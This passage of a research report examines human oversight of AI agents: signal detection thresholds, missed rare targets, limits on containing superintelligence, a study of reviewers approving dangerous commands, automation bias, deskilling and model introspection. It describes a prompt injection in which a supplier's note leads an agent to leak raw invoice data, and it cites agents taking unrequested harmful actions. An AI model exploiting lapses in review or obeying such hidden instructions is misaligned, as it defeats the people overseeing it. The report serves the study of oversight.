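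If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the supervisor's best choice is to let 77 of the 100 harmful actions pass. The original setting, with its 10,000 alarms, is best only if a miss is about 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio might be too low for a deleted medical database and too high for a badly named file. An organisation that demands a 90 per cent hit rate has implicitly decided how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

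*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a supervisor working with a monitor should use two thresholds, a lower one when the monitor has raised an alert and a higher one when it has not. If a monitor had produced the alarms in the example, about one in 112 flagged actions would be harmful, compared with about one in 99,000 of the rest. It is therefore reasonable for the supervisor to give weight to the monitor's output, and doing so becomes automation bias only if the supervisor stops checking.

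### Why people miss rare targets

The calculations so far hold d′ fixed and let the supervisor choose the threshold deliberately. In practice, people also shift the threshold without being told to. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied searches like those for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms, where most images contain no target. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to it.

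*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence to report one: their criterion became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other things, showed no reliable change. A leading explanation adds a second threshold, for how long a person looks before deciding nothing is there.

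Some of this shift is sensible, since β* also rises as harm becomes rarer. It becomes a problem when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening, because the searcher may adjust to the base rate and give too little weight to the consequences of each error.

The true size of the effect is uncertain. Smaller studies in the pool tended to find larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the rare-target conditions also had targets in 2 to 5 per cent of trials, far more often than the one in 10,000 of the invented example. For lower rates, the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a luggage-screening game in which players found 92 per cent of targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only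 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The rare and common targets were different items, though, and some may have been harder to see.

Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Some experiments without feedback, in which people classified one item at a time, found the opposite, with people stretching a category to include milder cases as examples of it became rare. A supervisor of an AI agent seldom learns about a miss straight away, so laboratory results with constant feedback may overstate the problem. But a long run of approvals after which nothing goes wrong could influence the supervisor in much the same way as being told "correct" each time.

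Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. Mind wandering can partly mimic a strict criterion, because someone who is not really looking reports nothing, which lowers both hits and false alarms. But loosening the criterion would do little for a person who has stopped looking, who would need breaks or a less monotonous task.

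Few remedies for missed rare targets have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and other colleagues tried, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Searchers found more rare targets only when the researchers inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into the long stretches where targets were rare. False alarms also increased, as would be expected if the bursts lowered the threshold for reporting a target without improving anyone's ability to see one.

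### Whether a perfect detector is possible

A supervisor with noisy evidence will always make some mistakes. Even giving a checking program an AI system's complete code would not guarantee a correct prediction of whether the system will cause harm. Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can work out, shows that no such checker can be right about every program.

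The general result is Rice's theorem, which the mathematician H. G. Rice published in 1953. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given property of what programs compute, such as "gives the answer 7 for some input", unless every program has the property or none does. The theorem doesn't cover how a program is written or how long it takes. Anyone can check whether a program is shorter than 100 lines, or whether it finishes within 1,000 steps by running it for that many.

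Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021). They start from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure solves it for every program. If one did, a programmer could make its prediction wrong by writing a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite, running forever if the procedure predicted it would stop and stopping otherwise.

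The argument about harm then goes as follows:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm could correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T that runs in isolation, so that it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program that first runs T and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program causes harm if and only if T stops.
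5. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since no procedure can do that for every T, Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, could simulate any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that no procedure could be guaranteed to stop the machine whenever it was going to cause harm and to let it run otherwise.

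The proof in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* is sound, but it rules out less than the title suggests. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is also pessimistic about containing powerful AI, points out that the result holds only for arbitrary programs. A procedure that fails on some programs may still be right about the one a company wants to deploy. In a *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge argued that the result does not preclude practical work on safety. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves observe that people use phones every day without proof that an app won't set off a catastrophe. They doubt that people could have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence, but that doubt is separate from the proof.

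A supervisor can also refuse whatever they cannot verify. The proof concerns a checker that must answer "harmful" or "harmless" correctly every time. If the checker may also answer "don't know", it can approve only the programs it can prove harmless, and the supervisor can reject the rest. No harmful program is then approved, but some harmless ones may be rejected, which are false alarms. In the extreme case, a supervisor who rejects everything misses no harm but can't use the system at all.

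Developers can reduce that drawback by restricting what they build. Engineers already use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a required property, for restricted software such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. That may be true of the whole system, but its permissions can be much simpler than its reasoning. A filter that blocks deletions on a shared server only has to recognise a deletion command, not predict everything the agent might do. This works as long as the agent cannot run arbitrary code that reaches the server some other way.

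A supervisor can also watch a program as it runs. It may be impossible to work out in advance whether the program will ever send a forbidden command, but it is often easy to see whether it is trying to send one now. Gaube and colleagues describe real-time oversight as people halting or overriding individual outputs before harm occurs. This works when the violation is visible in a single step that the supervisor can block. It works less well for harm that builds up over many steps that each look harmless, or for harm by omission. If a hospital system is supposed to alert a nurse and hasn't yet done so, a supervisor can't tell from watching that it has failed unless someone has set a deadline.

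## How much harmful behaviour human reviewers catch

A reviewer has to notice a harmful step to stop it, even when the step is visible and easy to block. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how often people notice such steps, alongside its decision to make an automated monitor the default in Claude Code.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and approved or refused the agent's requests as they came up. They knew the study was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

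Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the dangerous command. That is 13.6 per cent, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The automated monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so an ideal reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are not simply agreeing to everything. But many avoid some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with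 permission checks switched off.

Estimating the testers' d′ (sensitivity) and c (criterion) requires a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic does not report for them. The 3 per cent of prompts that users reject in ordinary use can serve as a rough substitute. With the 13.6 per cent hit rate, this gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 1.5. On these figures, the testers were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and reluctant to refuse any command.

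The substitute false-alarm rate is rough because it comes from different people working on their own projects. Some of their refusals were presumably correct refusals of harmful commands, and others may only have meant that the user preferred a different approach. The testers' d′ would be about 1.2 if their real false-alarm rate was 1 per cent, but about 0.2 if it was 10 per cent. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret. With false alarms fixed at 3 per cent, d′ falls from 0.9 to 0.2. But if tired testers refused only about 0.5 per cent of harmless commands, d′ would not have changed, and the whole drop in refusals of harmful commands would come from a stricter criterion for refusing.

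Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the average may not describe any individual tester. It would be about the same if one tester in seven read the prompts and recognised the danger immediately while the other six approved them without reading. Clearer wording would do little to help people who do not read the prompt.

The testers also had little reason to care about the outcome, so a developer whose own work is at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, unlike the request to delete old git branches, which looked routine. The hit rate in everyday use could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6 per cent.

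Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was justifying a change to its product. It gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor in this study either, so the 89 per cent hit rate is hard to interpret. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those using the monitor. But a model graded the sessions, and the people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

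Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems an organisation depends on. This is consistent with the study if such reviews are rare enough to get someone's full attention, but the study did not test reviews of that kind.

Reviewers caught a much larger share of harmful actions in two smaller experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. People who approved each action separately stopped about 60 per cent of those that did. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which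 broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45 per cent of the harmful requests.

In these two experiments, between 39 and 50 per cent of the requests were harmful, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session. The low-prevalence effect would lead people to refuse less often in Anthropic's study. The tasks and participants also differed, so rarity may explain only part of the gap. Still, a hit rate from a test where harmful requests are common is probably a poor guide to how the same people would do at work.

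### Automation bias in medicine

Automation bias can lead a person to fail to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to follow a wrong recommendation without checking it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots did both. Their error rates were around 55 per cent, even though the information they needed to catch the mistake was in the cockpit.

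Medical researchers have since run similar experiments with language models. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included evaluating its output critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

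Doctors with error-free suggestions scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed suggestions scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The scores cover all six cases, so if the whole difference came from the three with planted errors, doctors scored about 28 points lower on those three.

The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the difference may come from the absence of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline without AI. Incorrect AI recommendations reduced participants' accuracy significantly below that baseline.

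Doctors sometimes abandon a correct answer when an AI system disagrees with it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these (65 per cent).

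In those 48 decisions, the physicians resisted the wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the model's sources supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others, which would have made both the answers and their sources more convincing.

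Automation bias can also coexist with a large overall benefit. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial, run by the tool's developers, in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. Of 5,264 diagnoses made with AI, 477 went from wrong to right and 32 (0.6 per cent) lost accuracy. This is good evidence that the tool helped. But the 0.6 per cent is a share of all diagnoses, including the many where the AI was correct, so it does not show how often the pathologists caught the tool's mistakes.

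### Fading vigilance

People also check less as they get used to a system. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this in 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. They compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews for 400 reviewers who had done at least ten such reviews each.

Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, while requests for changes halved from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. The reviewers' comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to be the ones whose comments fell most. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

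Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. If it did, some of the extra approvals were justified, and reviewers would also have had less to comment on. Reviews also took longer to arrive, with the median rising from 3.9 to 13.5 hours after submission, probably because submissions spent longer in a queue. The study therefore shows that reviewers' behaviour changed, but not that they missed more defects.

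Reviewers may lose attention faster when prompts tell them little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

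In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which would have left about 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

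### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

If reviewers miss this much, a law that requires human review might reassure the public more than it protects them. Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. In his view, people cannot do what the policies ask of them, so the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and both the agency and the software vendor can avoid responsibility for the harm.

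Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the system. He did not propose letting the algorithm decide without people.

People do catch errors under some conditions. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers refused 76 per cent of harmful requests when the prompt stated the action's consequences. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who answered first kept 65 per cent of their correct answers when the model disagreed. Gaube and colleagues also expect oversight to work only under certain conditions. They accept that it may be impossible in some settings and that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

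This reply weakens Green's claim about what people can do, but it supports his demand for evidence. The arrangement in which Anthropic's testers missed 86 per cent of dangerous commands could satisfy a rule that only requires a person to approve each action. It would be harder to satisfy a rule that required a measured hit rate under realistic conditions with a token reviewer.

### Whether supervisors lose their skills

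In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system does, the less the people supervising it practise the task and the less they know about the current situation. They are then less prepared to take over when the system fails, which is when their skill matters most.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who delegate work to agents get less practice at looking for evidence and doubting what they read. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They present this loop as a risk and do not measure it.

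The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. AI software can highlight suspected growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four centres in Poland. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before their centres introduced AI to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

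The study covered 1,443 procedures, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, and the two periods may have differed in other ways, such as the mix of patients or the season.

A more recent study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. The researchers followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted how often each doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres.

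| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved significantly while using AI. After the researchers took the AI away, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's estimate of 0.69 is outside that range, but its own interval of 0.53 to 0.89 overlaps with it. The Norwegian study had limited data on some of the inexperienced doctors, three of whom performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

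The two studies do not settle whether AI assistance causes doctors to lose skill. In both, the doctors still handled the camera and looked at the screen themselves. A programmer who hands whole tasks to an agent gives up much more practice, so the loss of skill could be larger, but neither study can show this. Both studies also measured how well doctors find growths without AI, which is related to noticing an AI system's mistakes but is a different skill.

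### Remedies that researchers have tested

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps people refuse harmful requests. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report, and the agent then asks to send that report to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

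Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The simplest gave a short description of the action, and the next added exact details such as the file and recipient. A fuller version added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The last contained the same facts as the log version but connected them in a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice data. The refusal rates give the following estimates of d′ and c:

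| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

More information made people better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but also more likely to refuse. Most of the gain came from adding facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the data are also compatible with no difference. The fuller prompts took about twice as long to judge as the short description, which would be a heavy burden for someone who sees hundreds a day. The consequence statement also depends on a monitor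 that tracks where each file came from. In a separate test, that monitor detected 89.2 per cent of violations, and a reviewer would get no consequence statement for those it missed.

Reducing the number of decisions seems an obvious response to fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and shows that, in the model, asking about every action can be less safe than asking about fewer, but it did not test human reviewers. Anthropic found that users reject far more plans than single commands, which suggests that people engage more with larger decisions. However, users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they have noticed a danger.

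Yan's experiment shows that fewer prompts do not guarantee better protection. One group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But the group let through about 60 per cent of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with about 40 per cent among people who approved every action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the difficult decisions still came back to them, and they approved many. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval. Yan compared whole permission systems, so the experiment does not show why this group approved more.

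Explanations have a mixed record. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, a recommendation with an explanation made people more willing to agree but no more accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that explanations sometimes fail because a wrong answer can be more persuasive when a source appears to support it. An explanation is more likely to help if it gives the reviewer a quick way to check the answer.

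Gaube and colleagues suggest that effective oversight may require systems to communicate their uncertainty. But a confidence score can improve a reviewer's sensitivity, in the signal detection sense, only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. An agent that has misunderstood "old branches", for example, may be entirely confident about deleting them.

The doctors in Pakistan were still susceptible to bad advice after 20 hours of training. Because every participant had received the training, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people to notice when their attention is fading, along with enforced breaks, task rotation and regular practice without AI. Breaks are worth trying because refusals dropped after 50 prompts, but Anthropic did not test whether a break would restore the testers' attention.

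Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people record their own judgement before they see the AI's, so that they have an independent answer to compare with it. Chanda and colleagues ran their study this way, but all of their physicians answered first, so the study cannot show how much the order helped. Answering first also means doing the task twice, which removes much of the time saved by using AI. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

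## Self-awareness and the limits of one's own judgement

A person who records their own answer before seeing an AI system's still has to decide how far to trust their own judgement. If they don't realise a question is beyond their ability, they have no reason to ask a colleague for help. Good supervision therefore seems to require some kind of self-awareness, but the word covers several abilities, and a supervisor can do without some of them.

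### Four senses of self-awareness

Self-awareness can mean the conscious experience of oneself. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (Elamrani, 2025) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, what an experience feels like, from functional consciousness, the information processing behind it. *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (Rousse, 2026) describes ordinary experience as including a minimal sense that it is one's own, even without reflection.

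Self-awareness can also mean metacognition, or judging how reliable one's own judgements are. A content moderator uses metacognition when she realises that she doesn't know enough slang to tell a threat from a joke. A more general kind of self-awareness is knowing one's own dispositions and biases. A recruiter may know that he favours applicants from his old university, or that he approves almost anything late in the day. Supervisors can also know their own situation: what they have the authority to stop, who else is checking, and whether the case in front of them is real or a test. A reviewer who wrongly believes that a colleague will check the same command later may let it through.

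Supervision depends most directly on metacognition, because supervisors have to choose which of their own decisions to pass to someone else. An organisation can partly replace metacognition with rules, such as sending every child's scan to a paediatric specialist, but rules only cover difficulties that someone foresaw. Knowing their own biases also matters, though other people can often identify these from records of past decisions. Supervisors can learn much of what they need to know about their situation from clear instructions. It is less clear that conscious experience contributes anything.

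### Whether experience helps with detection

Philosophers often imagine a zombie, a being that functions exactly like a person but has no inner experience. A zombie reviewing Claude Code's permission prompts would, by definition, refuse the same commands as its human twin, so it would have the same hit rate and false-alarm rate. If such a being is possible, inner experience adds nothing to detection beyond what the processing provides.

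The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache reject this division between two kinds of consciousness in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). On their theory, a person is conscious of something when it enters a "global workspace", from which many separate brain processes can use it for reasoning, speech and action. They think consciousness is nothing more than this, so anything that processed information in the same way would also be conscious. Other contributors to the collection accept that the two kinds of consciousness are different concepts, and are very uncertain whether language models have experience.

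A middle position is that zombies might be conceivable even though human brains happen to do their careful checking through conscious experience. Neither this position nor Dehaene and Naccache's gives an organisation a reason to test supervisors separately for experience, because any benefit from experience should appear in the hit rate.

Experience is also not enough. Rousse gives the example of a cat that has learned to connect the sound of a tin opener with food. The cat presumably feels some anticipation, but it can't ask whether the sound is good evidence. Rousse contrasts this with reflective self-consciousness, which includes treating a belief as a commitment, noticing when evidence conflicts with it, revising it because it was wrong, and explaining all this when asked. A supervisor who must answer for decisions needs something close to that. Language models readily change their answers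 during a conversation, but for Rousse the issue is whether they do so because an earlier claim was mistaken or only because the input has changed.

### Calibration

Researchers can measure metacognition by asking supervisors how confident they are in their judgements. A supervisor is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 90 per cent of those made with 90 per cent confidence are correct.

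Suppose three supervisors each judge the same 100 acts, and each is right 80 times.

| Supervisor | Stated confidence | Number of acts | Correct judgements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana | 80% | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Ben | 85% | 80 | 68 (85%) |
| Ben | 60% | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Chloe | 95% | 80 | 68 (85%) |
| Chloe | 90% | 20 | 12 (60%) |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence never varies, so it can't help her choose which cases to escalate. If she escalates 20 cases at random, they will include, on average, four of her 20 mistakes. Ben is also calibrated, but he is less sure about some cases than others. If he escalates the 20 he is less sure about, they will include eight of his mistakes. Chloe is less sure about the same cases as Ben, but she is overconfident. Her confidence never falls below 70 per cent, so a rule to escalate anything below that level would not escalate any of her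 cases.

Signal detection theory can separate these problems if the thing to detect is whether one's own judgement is correct. Ben and Chloe gave their higher confidence rating to 85 per cent of their correct judgements and 60 per cent of their wrong ones, so their d′ is about 0.8, while Ana's is 0. Showing Chloe her record might be enough to correct her confidence ratings, but Ana would have to learn to tell hard cases from easy ones.

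Like accuracy, calibration is a poor measure when harm is rare, because a supervisor who confidently approves everything can be perfectly calibrated and still miss all the harm.

### How well people know their own minds

People only partly understand their own judgement. In an influential 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe why they did something and give a plausible reason instead. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

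Confidence can have misleading sources too. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites research in which people's judgements of how well they had memorised something could rest on cues such as familiarity rather than on access to the memory itself. A supervisor could make a similar mistake about a command that looks familiar. In experiments on choice blindness, which Dehaene and Naccache also mention, people chose one of two photographs and the experimenter secretly gave them the other. They often failed to notice the switch and explained why they had preferred the photograph they were now holding.

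Emily Pronin and her colleagues described a related problem in 2002, which they called the bias blind spot. People recognised common biases in others but rated themselves as less susceptible. This is a problem for the AI Act's clause on automation bias, because supervisors can know that the bias exists, as the Act requires, and still each believe that it mainly affects their colleagues.

Dehaene and Naccache regard human introspection as real but largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. A reviewer who has worked through a plan line by line can probably explain their decision better than one who glanced at a prompt. But Rousse points out that a person may discover an implicit bias only by observing their own behaviour.

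### What models can say about their own habits

Language models have learned from so much human writing about thoughts, doubts and mistakes that they can produce convincing statements about themselves without any self-knowledge. A test of self-knowledge has to rule out this explanation.

To test whether models know their own dispositions, Betley, Bao and colleagues (*Tell me about yourself*, 2025) trained them on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky choices, without describing the behaviour in words. When asked, models trained on risky choices could describe themselves as inclined to take risks. Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) include this among the evidence that models can introspect without special training. They also cite a follow-up study that captured the effect with a single pattern of internal activity specific to the behaviour.

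The models' answers reflected what each had learned to do, so they were not just guessing from general text about AI. But the result doesn't show that they inspected themselves. Training on risky choices could cause a single internal change that makes a model both act and talk like a risk-taker. Either way, an accurate description would be useful to anyone choosing an AI supervisor. However, a model might be much worse at reporting a tendency to overlook one particular kind of data leak, which may not have an ordinary name the way a taste for risk does.

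Another approach is to compare a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same information about it. The models' confidence was also calibrated, and their predictions changed when researchers altered the models' behaviour. This is good evidence of knowledge that an outsider lacks. But Singh and colleagues note that a model could succeed by simulating its own response and reading off the answer, much as someone might find out whether they can spell a word by spelling it. The ability also came from training for the task, so the result doesn't show that a model without that training can recognise when its judgement is unreliable.

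### Placing a concept inside a model

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested a model's self-reports by changing its internal activity. A language model processes text by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through successive layers of calculation. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked it to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that represented the word. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activity, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. He added the pattern to its activations on some trials and nothing on others.

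To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought before the word for it appeared in its answer, and then name the right one. Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, did this about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought.

Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The model's d′ would be about 1.0 at that rate and about 1.7 at 0.5 per cent, with a strict criterion in both cases. These d′ values probably understate detection alone, because the model also had to give the right name to succeed.

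The text was the same whether or not Lindsey had injected anything, so the reports were not guesses from the text. Injection at the same strength did not produce more yes answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so it did not simply make Opus 4.1 say yes. Still, the model usually failed. Once, after Lindsey had injected "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

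The model did much worse when nobody told it about the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injection. This matters for supervision because a supervisor usually gets no warning that its own judgement may be unreliable.

In another experiment, which resembles choice blindness, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intentional. The model apparently used some trace of its earlier activity to decide whether it had meant the word, and a false trace could mislead it.

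### Self-knowledge or a sense that something is odd

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest models that anyone can download. At the most favourable layer, Qwen detected 54 per cent of injections and Llama 32 per cent, with no false alarms in a few dozen control trials. But neither named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's wrong answers, 75 per cent were "apple".

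Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice something unusual without knowing what it is, then invent the content. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. At one setting, Qwen claimed in 29 per cent of trials to feel that it had hands, and in 16 per cent to detect Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than this, so a general readiness to say yes cannot fully explain those reports. At many other layers, though, it claimed that a different model had received an injection as often as it reported its own.

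Other researchers disagree about how much of the effect is real. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that injection shifted a model's answers towards "yes" on all kinds of questions, which entirely explained its apparent success at yes-or-no detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports stronger evidence for the effect in Google's Gemma 3. Before being trained to act as an assistant, the model reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. After that training, it detected some injections with no false alarms. The study traced this ability to a group of internal features that respond to the injection and suppress a default answer of "no".

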